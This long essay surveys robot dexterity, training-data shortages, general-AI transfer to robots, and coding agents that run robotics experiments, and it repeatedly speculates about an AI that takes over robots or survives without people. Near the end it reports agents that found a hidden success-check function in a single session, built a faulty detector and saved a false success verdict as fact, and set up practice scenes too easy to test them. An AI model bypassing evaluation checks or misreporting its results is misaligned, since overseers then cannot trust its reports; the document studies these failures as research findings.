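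Industry has mostly solved the problem by using simpler grippers instead of fingers. The standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s, and the main alternative is a suction cup. According to Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. He also describes how online shops and robot makers adapted to each other, with soft packaging that suction cups can grab easily. An AI could make similar adaptations on a large scale in factories it designed itself, but this approach would help much less in an old power plant.

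Battery life is a smaller problem. In a short trade article, *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*, Blake (2026) reports that humanoids run for two to four hours, while industrial shifts last eight to twelve. This raises costs, but an owner can swap batteries, buy extra robots or run a cable to a robot that stays in one place. Cables and charging points are harder to provide in a crawl space or at a remote mine.

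Wear could matter more to an AI that has to manage without people. Lee points out that a cut finger heals and nobody knows how to manufacture anything similar, so a robot with a worn elbow motor has to go back to the factory. Frequent breakdowns would still be tolerable if robots could repair one another. If a robot runs for $H$ hours between breakdowns and each repair takes $R$ hours of robot labour, the fleet spends about $R/H$ of its working time on repairs. If robots break down every 100 hours and each repair takes five hours, that is 5%, which an AI could easily absorb.

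Repair is among the hardest work to automate. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* estimates that a third of the tasks in an economy devoted to making more machines need movement and manual dexterity. About half of this hands-on work is in factories, and 18% is in maintenance and repair, where breakdowns are never routine and the faulty part is often somewhere cramped. So robots may become good at production well before they can maintain themselves, and people will have to fix them until they can.

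### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Brooks argues that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous through their makers' current methods. Figure and Tesla plan to train their robots largely on video of people doing things with their hands. The companies hope enough of this data will produce dexterity, as enough text produced fluent language models, but Brooks thinks they have misread those earlier successes.

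He looks at three cases in which a network learned from vast amounts of data: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he says, engineers first put the raw signal into a form suited to learning. They cut speech into short frames and separated its frequencies. They arranged pixels in a grid, and gave the network layers modelled on the visual systems of animals, so that it would recognise a cat anywhere in the picture. They divided text into word fragments and turned each into a list of numbers. This preparation drew on existing technologies for recording and transmitting speech, images and writing. No standard technology exists for recording, storing and playing back what a hand feels, so developers have neither the recordings nor a good idea of what to extract from them.

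The argument also depends on touch being essential for dexterity. Brooks's main evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from their first profitable use, and he calls human-like manual ability within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. But his forecast has held for its first year. Centrum.cz notes that nobody has yet publicly shown that humanoids on a car production line pay for themselves.

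One reply is that other sensors could substitute for touch. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Collier compares this with driverless cars, where lidar and radar make up for what a camera can't do as well as an eye. A robot might likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a hand gripping an object hides the point of contact from any sensor farther away. The substitutes would have to sit in or very near the fingers, where there is little room and a lot of wear.

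A better reply is that people can do a surprising amount without touch. The woman in the video did light the match. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* adds that people with permanently numb fingers learn to guide their hands by eye, and that some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, a pair of rigid, cable-operated fingers with almost no sense of touch. These examples suggest that touch mostly makes work faster and smoother. But the people using those hooks have human brains and many years of practice. The reply therefore works only for an AI that can compensate for a poor body as well as people do, and no current robot policy can.

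Some direct evidence also counts against Brooks. In 2025 his colleague Benjie Holson published a "Humanoid Olympics", a list of everyday tasks that he judged too hard for robots at the time, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within a few months Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*. These were only demonstrations, and Holson has since set harder tasks that remain undone. But the demonstrations showed that vision can take a robot further than Holson, an experienced roboticist, expected.

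Researchers have begun to collect the touch data that Brooks says is missing. In *TouchBridge* (2026), people demonstrate tasks with their own hands while the system records touch, and software converts the recordings for a robot. Collecting demonstrations this way was seven times faster than teleoperation. Policies trained on 60 such demonstrations per task succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for policies trained on 60 teleoperated ones. Both rates are far below what a factory needs. However, if touch recordings become this quick to make, Brooks's argument would describe what companies were doing in 2025 rather than a lasting limit.

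### What a person can do through a robot

Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot, can test a robot's body separately from its intelligence. If the operator can do a task that the robot's own policy can't, the body is good enough for that task and the problem was control. If the operator fails, the body may still be capable of the task, since the video may have lagged or the controls may have given no sense of force.

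This makes teleoperated demonstrations more informative than they may seem. Sanctuary AI acknowledges in *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* that people are controlling the robots in most of its videos. Such videos show what the hardware can do, although they provide no evidence of autonomy.

In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) to include the ability to do things like "using arbitrary teleoperated robots after very little practice." This definition is not by itself evidence that such an AI is near. A commenter in the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* argues that if a cheap program could operate a robot as well as an ordinary person can, making such robots would immediately be very profitable, and there would be billions of them within a few years.

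Experiments can partly settle whether existing bodies are that capable. In *SAPS* (2026), a leading vision-language-action model controlled a standard laboratory arm without help. It succeeded in 50% of attempts to pick up and place an object, 25% to close a drawer and 5% to open a cabinet. When a person's corrections were added to the model's commands, average success over the three tasks rose to between 93% and 98%, depending on how the system combined the two. The arm was clearly able to open the cabinet, so the problem was in the model.

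On easier work, the gap between human operators and autonomous policies can nearly disappear. In *Teleopit* (2026), operators controlling a humanoid picked up a bottle from a table and put it in a box in 96 of 100 trials. Two policies trained on recordings of the operators succeeded on their own in 18 of 20 and 19 of 20 trials, too few trials to tell whether they were worse than the operators. However, the policies had learned only one task in one setting, while the operators could have switched to another task.

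A fair test of the robot's body also compares it with bare hands. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people picked up pens in about 7 seconds with their own hands and about 31 seconds through a pair of robot arms. The robot made them about four times slower, but they succeeded in all 40 attempts either way. Some of the delay came from the controls, since folding a towel through the robot took between 157 and 234 seconds depending on which teleoperation system people used. An AI connected directly to the motors might avoid part of that delay.

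These tasks require little finger dexterity. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) goes further and claims that its operators reach human-level skill at manipulating objects within a robot hand. The researchers then trained policies to fit a light bulb, hammer and brush, using 50 demonstrations for each task. The hammering policy's failures occurred while it was driving the nail, when it had to sustain repeated contact force. Brooks would predict this kind of difficulty. Yet if the claim about the operators is correct, the hand itself was capable of the work.

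If a skilled person can do so much through a robot, companies should already be hiring remote operators in low-wage countries, but few seem to be doing so. Another commenter in the same forum thread thinks this is because on-site workers are still much cheaper than robots for many jobs. The measurements are consistent with this. A teleoperated robot that takes four times as long as a person working by hand produces a quarter of the output, which has to cover the cost of both the robot and its operator. An AI operator might cost very little, but the robot would still be slow and would still have to be paid for. An AI trying to survive without people might use such robots even where they would be unprofitable for a company.

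Short trials also cannot measure durability. Each lasts seconds or minutes, so a robot hand can pass the teleoperation test and still wear out within a week. Even an AI that controlled the hand perfectly would then need a person to repair it, or another robot with hands good enough to do the job.

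## How general AI progress could carry over to robots

If a person can do a job by remotely controlling a robot but the robot's own policy can't, a better policy would make the same machine useful. Many developers hope to get that policy by building robot models on top of general AI models trained on web data. If general ability carries over to movement, capable robots could follow soon after very capable AI. Otherwise, someone has to collect the missing training data in the physical world, which takes time, machines and, for now, people.

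### From web data to motor commands

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence built one of the strongest vision-language-action models. The company started with Gemma 3, an open model with 4 billion parameters already trained on images and text. It then attached an "action expert", a smaller network with 860 million parameters that produces movements.

Researchers then train the combined model on recordings from many kinds of robots, video of people doing tasks, and more data from the web. The training is ordinary imitation, except that the model also receives the last few seconds of observations and a more detailed prompt.

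The prompt gives the task ("peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler"), and labels for the recording's speed, its quality and any mistakes in it. The labels let the model learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them, because operators can ask for top quality and no mistakes when the robot is working.

The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into 50 movement commands. This lets it choose one of several good ways to grasp a cup instead of averaging them, which might make the robot reach for the space in between. On most of the company's robots, 50 commands cover one second. The robot carries out the first 15 to 25, looks again and gets a new set.

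Such a model learns a lot from web data. π0.7 is much better than its predecessors at unusual requests, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. Planning ability carries over too. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes a Google model that talks to people, looks things up and plans multi-step tasks, while a separate vision-language-action model controls the movements.

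Web data contains much less information about force and contact. A photograph of a wrench on a bolt looks the same whether the bolt is about to turn or about to shear. The robot recordings don't fully supply this information either, because π0.7 receives camera images and joint positions but no touch measurements. The model outputs target positions, and a simple controller drives the motors towards them, so the model sets the force only indirectly.

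Scores for an earlier Google model show the same pattern, in which seeing and understanding carried over well but moving in new ways did not. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives an average progress score of 0.83 in conditions like those in training, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 when the instructions were new, 0.70 when the task was new and 0.54 when the robot had to generalise to new actions.

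### Unfamiliar kitchens, tasks and bodies

The 2026 models do better at this, though no result yet comes close to dependable work in unfamiliar places. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions. It followed a much larger share of the instructions than earlier models did. However, this measure counts individual instructions, so scoring well on it is easier than finishing whole jobs. A robot that follows 90% of instructions would complete only 59% of five-step jobs without an error. Figure's 56% in 30 new homes counted only completed tasks, so the gap between it and π0.7's result may be smaller than it looks.

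A test on a new robot body is more surprising. Physical Intelligence had collected its shirt-folding data mostly on small, light arms, and had none from the pair of long, heavy industrial arms used in the test. π0.7 still succeeded in folding shirts with the industrial arms 80% of the time. It approached the cloth from straight above, whereas the human operators of the small arms had tilted the gripper. Ten of the company's best operators, with an average of 375 hours of experience, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried the task on the industrial arms.

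On this one task, a robot model did about as well as skilled people at using an unfamiliar machine, an ability close to what Byrnes has in mind when he defines AGI. The operators would probably have improved with practice, though, and a robot that fails one time in five still needs supervision. According to Ai and colleagues, success rates are often above 90% for familiar tasks and 60 to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or task-robot combinations. They add that there is so much varied data that it's hard to know which tasks are really new to the model.

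π0.7 needs help with longer unfamiliar jobs. Asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer doesn't work, because the job has several stages and can take five minutes. But a person can coach the robot through it in words, one step at a time, without ever steering its arms. The researchers then trained a second model on the coaching, and it gave the instructions about as well as the person had.

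Coaching, in which a general model gives a robot step-by-step instructions, is perhaps the most direct way for general AI progress to reach robots. A model that can explain how to replace a pump bearing could guide a robot through the job, and each improvement in the model's knowledge would help immediately. The robot would still have to be able to carry out each step, and it might not be able to loosen a seized bolt.

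NVIDIA's GR00T 2, presented in November 2026, shows that a robot may need little practice to learn a new task. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports a test on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. The robot succeeded on average 40% of the time with no demonstrations, 71% with one per task and 95% with five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, and the extra training took about half an hour on a gaming graphics card.

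These numbers are inflated because NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already passed 80% after five demonstrations. We therefore can't infer from the 95% how it would do on an arbitrary new task. Still, the model learns impressively fast on the tasks where it works. An AI without people would have to produce the few demonstrations itself, perhaps by steering a robot slowly through the job once.

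GR00T 2 also has the weaknesses one would expect from its training. It doesn't process touch, and it sometimes misses small errors such as a half-turned screw. When NVIDIA added a language model to break long jobs into steps, the robots assembled toys in at least 97 of 100 attempts. In a rubbish-sorting task, however, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions, which would be fast enough for planning a repair but too slow for catching a slipping part.

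Google DeepMind (2026) makes broader claims for the models it announced in July. It says one controls a whole humanoid, "from feet to fingertips", and another adapts to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. How useful this adaptation is depends on how reliably the robot then works. But if a few hours of data are enough, an AI that took over different types of robots wouldn't need a long research project for each type.

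### The 100,000-year gap

All these models were trained on far less robot data than the text and images used to train a language model. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the difference. He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the words and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced the movements in it. The largest such dataset he knew of held about one year of data, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year. If robots collected one year of data each year, they would need about 100,000 years to match the vision-language model's dataset.

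This illustrates the shortage well but is a poor forecast, since nobody expects the rate of data collection to stay the same. If developers collected twice as much data each year as the year before, they would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. If they collected ten times as much each year, they would need about six years.

Data collection has grown quickly. GR00T 2 learned from 23,500 hours of teleoperated robots, 10,184 hours of people using hand-held grippers, and 402,730 hours of video from people who wore head cameras while they worked. The total is about 50 years of continuous recording, of which less than three years come from robots. By Goldberg's measure, this is still too small by a factor of 2,000.

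Robots may also not need 100,000 years of data. A model like π0.7 can already recognize a peeler and only has to learn how to use one. But a year of robot data may be mostly towel folding, while a language model's data covers almost everything people write about.

### Four ways to close it

Developers could pay for more teleoperation. Goldberg's 100,000 years come to about 880 million hours, which 44,000 operators working 2,000 hours a year could record in a decade. At $20 an hour, their wages would total roughly $18 billion, and the robots would be an additional cost. The largest technology companies could afford this if they believed it would work.

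Varied data would be harder to collect than many hours of data. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on unfamiliar tasks, although both trained on the same amount of data. The 44,000 operators would therefore have to work in a huge range of homes, workshops and power plants. Repeating a few tasks in a warehouse full of robots would help much less.

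Video of people is a cheaper source of varied examples. Goldberg notes that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, stacking and folding. He doubts it can help soon, because computer vision can't recover precise finger movements from flat images, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

Companies have partly avoided this problem by recording new video to train robots. NVIDIA gathered 17 times as many hours from head cameras as from teleoperated robots. Figure's model did far worse in new homes without its dataset of human behaviour. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models become able to learn from human video as they grow, which suggests that such video could become more useful over time.

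An AI that ruled through people could collect this kind of data in bulk. The head cameras on Cotra's AI-coached labourers would record footage that the AI could also use to train robots for the same work. The footage would not capture what the labourers' hands felt, so it would help least with jobs that depend on touch, such as freeing a rusted bolt.

Simulation could let robots gain more experience simply by using more computing power. Goldberg thinks it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. Handling depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

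NVIDIA, which sells the chips and software for simulation, is more optimistic. In *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on the company's blog, Docca (2026) writes that simulation now helps researchers teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. Contact matters in these tasks, so they are a fair test of Goldberg's doubts. But no one has an exact description of a corroded pump's shape, as manufacturers do for a new gear.

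A newer approach is to learn the simulator from data. A *learned world model* is a neural network that predicts what the cameras will see next. GR00T 2 predicts the next few seconds of video together with the movements that would produce them. π0.7 uses a separate world model to generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, then moves to match it. These images helped it fold shirts on the unfamiliar arms and move food from a microwave to a fridge, when its training data only showed food being moved from a fridge to a microwave.

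A world model trained on video learns only the aspects of contact that a camera can see. According to Inference Magazine, it is much easier to imagine very large world models helping with planning and coarse movements than with fine motor control. The 2026 results fit that expectation so far, since the robots use the pictures mainly to decide where to go and what to grasp.

The remaining source of data, and the one Goldberg prefers, is robots that already do paid work. He wants companies to combine learned models with traditional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then use the data those robots collect on the job to improve them and extend them to related tasks. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators help out.

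Five or six machines running nonstop for four years would produce Ambi's 22 years of data. Ten thousand such machines could close Goldberg's 100,000-year gap in a decade, and 100,000 could close it in one year. So if robots become useful enough to sell in large numbers, the shortage could end quickly. But customers won't buy general-purpose robots until the robots work, and more data from sorting packages wouldn't teach a robot to repair pumps.

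The data may also end up scattered among many owners. Eric Jang, who was then leading AI work at the robot maker 1X Technologies, warned in 2024 that a company selling only the "brain" depends on hardware makers and their customers, who may not want to share their data. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its models to outside robot owners, who upload their own data for further training, so it will soon learn how willing they are to share. An AI that controlled all the robots would not need owners to share their data.

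### What the unused computing power means

Robot developers also train their models with much less computing power than they could. Epoch AI estimated how many arithmetic operations went into training each of 26 models that researchers had tested on physical manipulation. It then fitted a trend to the largest models of each period. In August 2025 the trend for manipulation was about $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, around 1% of the trend for the largest AI models in other fields.

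Most of that 1% is training compute for the language and vision models inside robot models, which Epoch AI counts in full because they affect what the robot does. In the ten cases where it counted robot-specific training separately, the largest amount was about $10^{23}$ operations, roughly 1/2,000 of the frontier trend.

The estimate has large gaps. Epoch AI had to leave out many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their training compute closely enough. It also excluded the compute used to generate simulated training data. The upper end of its 90% confidence band for manipulation is five times the central estimate. At that upper end, the hundredfold difference would shrink to about twentyfold. The data stop in mid-2025, before the newest models.

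Even so, there was probably a large gap, which could be good or bad news for rapid progress. On the optimistic reading, robotics could catch up suddenly. Many of the best robot models come from companies that train much larger models for other purposes. These companies already have the chips to increase robot training a hundredfold without waiting for a new factory or data centre.

The pessimistic reading starts from the same fact. If these companies have the chips and don't use them for robots, they presumably don't expect much benefit from doing so. A formula that researchers often use for language models shows how this can happen:

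$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $D$ is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Using more computing power to train a bigger model shrinks the middle term, but with $D$ fixed, the error cannot fall below $E + B/D^{\beta}$. If robot models behave similarly, using a hundred times more computing power on the same recordings would soon stop helping.

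I think the pessimistic reading fits the present, and the optimistic one describes what could happen once enough data exists. Epoch AI similarly names scarce data and hardware limits as likely causes, and adds that progress could speed up if these constraints ease. It bases its belief that data is a key constraint on conversations with experts and on public commentary, so the compute figures alone don't establish it. Coefficient Giving expects that the data constraint could shift quickly as more robots go to work and simulation improves.

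Very capable AI would then matter most if it could turn spare computing power into useful experience, by building better simulators or extracting more from video. It couldn't use the whole hundredfold increase to make models bigger, though, because a robot has to react quickly. Even the smaller version of GR00T 2 that NVIDIA made to run inside a humanoid takes 124 milliseconds per prediction. A larger model could run in a data centre and send commands over a network. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, which might make remote control by a larger model practical for slow work.

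### How much more data would help

For language models, researchers have formulas called scaling laws that predict fairly well how much a given increase in data will reduce the error. Robotics has no equally dependable formulas. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) looked for equivalent ones for robot models, but Amelia Michael (2026), in an essay on how frontier AI models could leapfrog current robotics research, wrote that the field still had no standard scaling laws.

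The exponent in such a law would strongly affect how much data a reliable robot needs. Suppose a robot's failure rate falls in proportion to $D^{-\beta}$. Cutting it by a factor of ten, for example from 10% to 1%, then takes $10^{1/\beta}$ times as much data. That is 100 times as much if $\beta$ is 0.5, but 10,000 times as much if $\beta$ is 0.25. With the smaller exponent, even closing Goldberg's whole data gap would take a robot from 90% success to only a little over 99%. Developers would have to improve reliability further in some other way, such as letting the robot practise.

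The available experiments show that the type of data can matter as much as the amount. Ai and colleagues trained versions of π0.7 on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. Adding the worse recordings could make the model worse without labels for speed and quality, but with the labels it kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell.

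This weakens any forecast that only counts hours. It also suggests that a very capable AI could right away start labeling the recordings companies already have, far more carefully than is practical for people.

### Whether robots have kept up

Jang predicted in 2024 that AI with and without a body would reach human-level generality at about the same time. He argued that the hardware was ready and that developers of language models increasingly face the same engineering problems as roboticists, such as dealing with unpredictable surroundings and knowing when a model can handle a situation. His prediction could still come true, but the two kinds of AI have since progressed less evenly than it suggests.

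Robots are far better at moving around than at handling objects. A separate Epoch AI report on industrial, household and navigation tasks finds that robots already deliver food in several cities, carry goods through warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure with high reliability. Most handling and assembly tasks are still largely confined to the laboratory. The main exception is simple work in controlled places, especially warehouse picking. This is what one would expect if general AI progress in seeing and planning carried over to robots while their skill at physically handling objects lagged behind.

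Manipulation has nevertheless improved quickly from a low base. Physical Intelligence says that its first general model, from October 2024, and others of that period were tested in places much like those in their training data. By April 2025 its next model could clean up an unfamiliar kitchen or bedroom, though far from perfectly. A year later π0.7 could fold shirts using unfamiliar robot arms. Manipulation models in mid-2025 used about as much training compute as the largest language models had in 2022. If the two fields improve in the same way, manipulation might be about three years behind, but the data shortage makes that doubtful.

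Michael explains that better general models have helped robots little because robot developers mostly use small, open vision-language models to interpret instructions and recognise objects. Physical Intelligence's first model contained one with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix has one with 7 billion. Once such a model can reliably find a wrench on a table, a smarter one doesn't make the arm move any better, so new frontier models seem to have little direct effect on robotics.

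She thinks this could change abruptly. Above some level of ability, a frontier model might control robots directly or use simpler models for the fast movements. It might also build simulations accurate enough to replace most physical practice, or work out from existing video what the camera didn't record. Any of these would bypass the slow collection of robot data, so a forecast based on the pace of that collection could badly underestimate progress. A robotics company might get a much better robot model soon after a language model's release.

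If Michael is right, slow progress in robotics today is only weak evidence that it will stay slow. But nobody knows how capable a model would have to be, and she acknowledges that robots might need a lot of physical data even with a very capable model. She notes that coding agents, though useful elsewhere, haven't yet dramatically sped up robotics. This may be because the missing data is essential, but it may also be because few laboratories have let such agents work with robots. She found only a handful of exceptions, including Waddle Labs, a start-up that wants agents like Claude Code to write control programs or direct smaller robot models.

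## AI agents that run robotics experiments

About a dozen more systems that let coding agents work with robots appeared in the second half of 2026, adding to the handful Michael had found. A *coding agent* is a language model that can write programs, run them, read the results and try again. In *automated robotics research*, such agents propose robot experiments, run and judge them, and keep whatever improves the robot. An AI that did this well could teach robots the physical skills that web data lacks, perhaps without people in the lab.

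Suppose a researcher wants to teach a robot to seat a new bearing in a pump. Somebody first has to lay out the parts and define success. The robot runs its current policy, and a judge decides whether the bearing sits properly. The researcher then changes the program or the training, and somebody takes the bearing out before the next attempt. Whatever worked should still be available when the robot moves on to a different pump.

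Language models at first handled only one step of this loop. In Eureka, a 2023 system, a language model wrote reward functions, the code that scores a robot's behaviour during reinforcement learning. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) reports that Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-designed ones on dexterous manipulation and walking tasks. In the paper's own case study, from March 2026, Claude handled much more of the loop, running more than 70 experiments with a simulated four-legged robot on rough ground. A person chose the broad direction, for example by telling Claude to consult a public reference design. Claude edited the rewards, started jobs on four graphics processors and stopped jobs that hung. It traced the hangs to terrain with boxes and stairs, which had made the earlier results hard to interpret. The best policy kept the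 robot going to the end of 97% of trials, and Claude reproduced that result five times.

### Setting up the task and resetting the scene

People still do much of the setup. *ENPIRE*, the study with eight two-armed robot stations, splits the work into two stages, and a person guides the first. For each task, the agents get a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. From these they write a program that recognises success, and they add safety limits and a routine that restores the scene. The person assesses the results and the agents correct them. In the second stage, the agents do the research without help and can't change any of this setup.

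The success detector for threading a zip tie, for example, takes under 150 milliseconds to crop the images from two cameras and check whether the strap passes through the head. ENPIRE treats the human effort as one-time work, because every robot working on the task can share the result. But people have to do that work again for each new task, so a robot that had to learn a thousand repair jobs would need a thousand such setups, unless agents learned to handle the first stage alone.

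ENPIRE's reset routine puts the robot straight back at the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment before a pin goes into its hole, so practice concentrates on the part most likely to fail. But a success rate measured from that point leaves out the earlier steps of the task.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made agents learn the reset as a second task, such as taking a banana back out of a bowl. The agents managed this, but the scenes they set up for themselves were too easy. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Only 10 of the 64 starts that Claude Opus 5 arranged required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 that a human operator arranged for the final test.

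Some outcomes of an experiment cannot be reset. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) contrasts software edits, which are cheap and reversible, with physical trials, which are costly and can do permanent damage. If a robot shears a bolt during practice, a person or machine has to bring a new one. The published experiments mostly use blocks, cups and pins, which survive many failures.

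Running the policy needs the least human help. An agent can write a *code policy*, an ordinary program that runs on the robot without a language model. It can use *live control*, in which the language model looks at new camera images before choosing each command. Or it can train a neural network to control the robot.

### Judging the outcome

ENPIRE's policies reached 99% success, but a trial counts as a success if the robot manages the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, then

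$$1-(1-p)^8 = 0.99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.44$$

A robot that fails on more than half of its tries could therefore reach 99%. The true rate per try could be higher or lower than 44%, because ENPIRE's tries aren't independent. The policy can see how the last try failed and correct for it, but a failure may also leave the object in a worse position. ENPIRE defends the measure on the grounds that recovery matters in dexterous work. That seems right when the robot can pick up a dropped pin and try again, but not when a bolt shears on the first try.

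For pin insertion, the agents had to reach 50 successes in a row. That is demanding by the field's standards, but it can't establish the reliability that factory work requires. A policy that succeeds 94% of the time will pass about one time in twenty, and an agent that keeps testing until it passes has many chances to do so.

All three of ENPIRE's coding agents solved Push-T in simulation, but two of them failed on the physical robot. In simulation, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 took twice as long. ENPIRE attributes the failures to friction and robot dynamics that vary between trials and between machines, whereas a simulator behaves the same way every time.

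Most of the agents tested in June had failed at physical Push-T. In October, the best agent in SEAR, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a code policy that solved it from all ten starting positions that the operator set up. The robots and time limits were different, so this isn't a clean measure of progress.

Agents can badly misjudge their own work. In one part of SEAR, agents practised without an outside judge and had to build their own success detectors. One Opus 5 run calibrated its detector on sixteen attempts, three of them failures. Nothing had moved in any of those three, so the detector had no example of an object landing in the wrong place. It marked 699 later attempts as successes, and 91% of those verdicts were wrong. The robot stopped whenever the detector reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another try at the grasp.

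The agent then saved the false verdict in its notes as a fact, which carried over into every later session. This run scored 4.6% overall, while two runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. A person who watched three of the videos would almost certainly have noticed the problem. Another agent might have noticed it too, but the loop didn't require anyone to recheck saved lessons.

In simulation, agents also used information that a physical robot wouldn't have. Opus 5 read the scene files, which describe the objects' geometry, in 1,533 of 1,743 runs on one set of tasks. The rules allowed this, and it helped. Wang, Li and colleagues tried to hide the function that checks for success in a pilot that they later dropped. Two of the models found another way to call it within a single session.

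### Changing the program or the training

An agent improves a program much faster if it can see how the robot failed. In *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for four simulated tasks and revised each program five times. The finished programs succeeded 15% of the time when the agent received only basic reports of each outcome, 46% when it also received the positions of the robot and objects as numbers, and 54% when it received video and joint movements instead. Each combination of task and feedback had only one session, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order of the last two figures, but both are far above the first.

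PyRUA-REAL also divides the work between two agents. An "engineer" writes code and runs trials, and a "researcher" chooses the approach and decides when to abandon it. Without the researcher, the engineer tended to keep adjusting details of a method that couldn't work. In all three physical tasks where the researcher stepped in after a series of failures, the next trial succeeded, though some of those trials might have succeeded anyway.

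An agent can also rewrite the code around a trained policy without changing the policy itself. In *RoboArchitect*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 several existing vision-language-action models whose weights it couldn't change. Opus 5 wrote the *harness*, the program that decides when to follow the model, when to use vision tools and when to command the arm directly. After each round, it studied recordings of the failures and revised the harness, up to five times. The average success rate rose from 9.7% to 43.3% in new arrangements of familiar tasks, and from 12.7% to 40.2% on tasks absent from the practice set.

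The individual fixes are easy to understand. One harness detected that the arm had jammed against a carton and lifted it clear. Another turned the wrist and reached in from the side when a shelf blocked the way from above. On one benchmark, the trained model commanded a fully open gripper at every step, so the harness bypassed the model and controlled the arm directly. Success in new scenes rose from zero to 87.5%, compared with 70.8% for a version of the same model given extra training for that benchmark. On unseen tasks, the version with extra training did better, succeeding 87.5% of the time compared with 66.7% for the harness.

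These results all come from simulation, and on one benchmark the harness did not improve performance in new scenes. Still, RoboArchitect suggests that existing robot models can do considerably more than their usual scores indicate, and that an AI could make use of some of that ability without collecting new data.

Other systems do without the trained model and build only programs. Wu and colleagues describe Graph-as-Policy, released in July 2026, as assembling graphs of computing steps from a library of skills. The agents in SEAR could also call a trained model, but when they started without saved skills, only 2% of the policies they wrote for the hardest simulated tasks did so.

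SEAR also let Opus 5 try something closer to ordinary robot learning, using successful attempts by its own code policies to train a vision-language-action model. On two sets of household tasks, the trained model came within two points of the code policies. On the hardest tasks it reached only 47%, compared with 68% for the code policies, mainly because a slow simulator yielded too few demonstrations. The model averaged 21% on tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94% on tasks with at least 300. It did better than the policy it had learned from on 15 of 305 tasks.

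### Keeping what works

An agent's success rate can rise even if it isn't learning, because it can make many attempts and keep the best one. Wang, Li and colleagues designed SEAR to separate learning from the benefit of repeated attempts, using 330 simulated tasks, five physical ones, seven language models and more than four years of agent running time. In simulation, they compared one long session with the best of three fresh sessions that were each a third as long. They also compared agents that kept a *library* of code and notes from earlier tasks with agents that started without one. A separate judge graded the finished policies on starting positions that the agents hadn't seen.

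Whether one long session beat several short ones depended on how quickly a model got its first success. On RoboLab, the hardest set, with 105 cluttered tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol typically took 21 minutes to succeed. It scored slightly higher in the best of three 40-minute sessions (48.5%) than in one two-hour session (46.9%). Kimi K3 typically took 88 minutes, and it scored 30.1% in the long session but only 6.4% in the best of three short ones. So for a fast model on a manageable task, much of what looks like learning within a session could be luck and repetition.

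The library gave a more convincing gain. Inheriting one raised the chance of beating the agent's earlier results by 8 to 10 percentage points, after allowing for the large variation between repeated runs of the same agent. It helped most when a model already succeeded on 30 to 80% of attempts, because weaker models saved little worth reusing and stronger ones had less room to improve.

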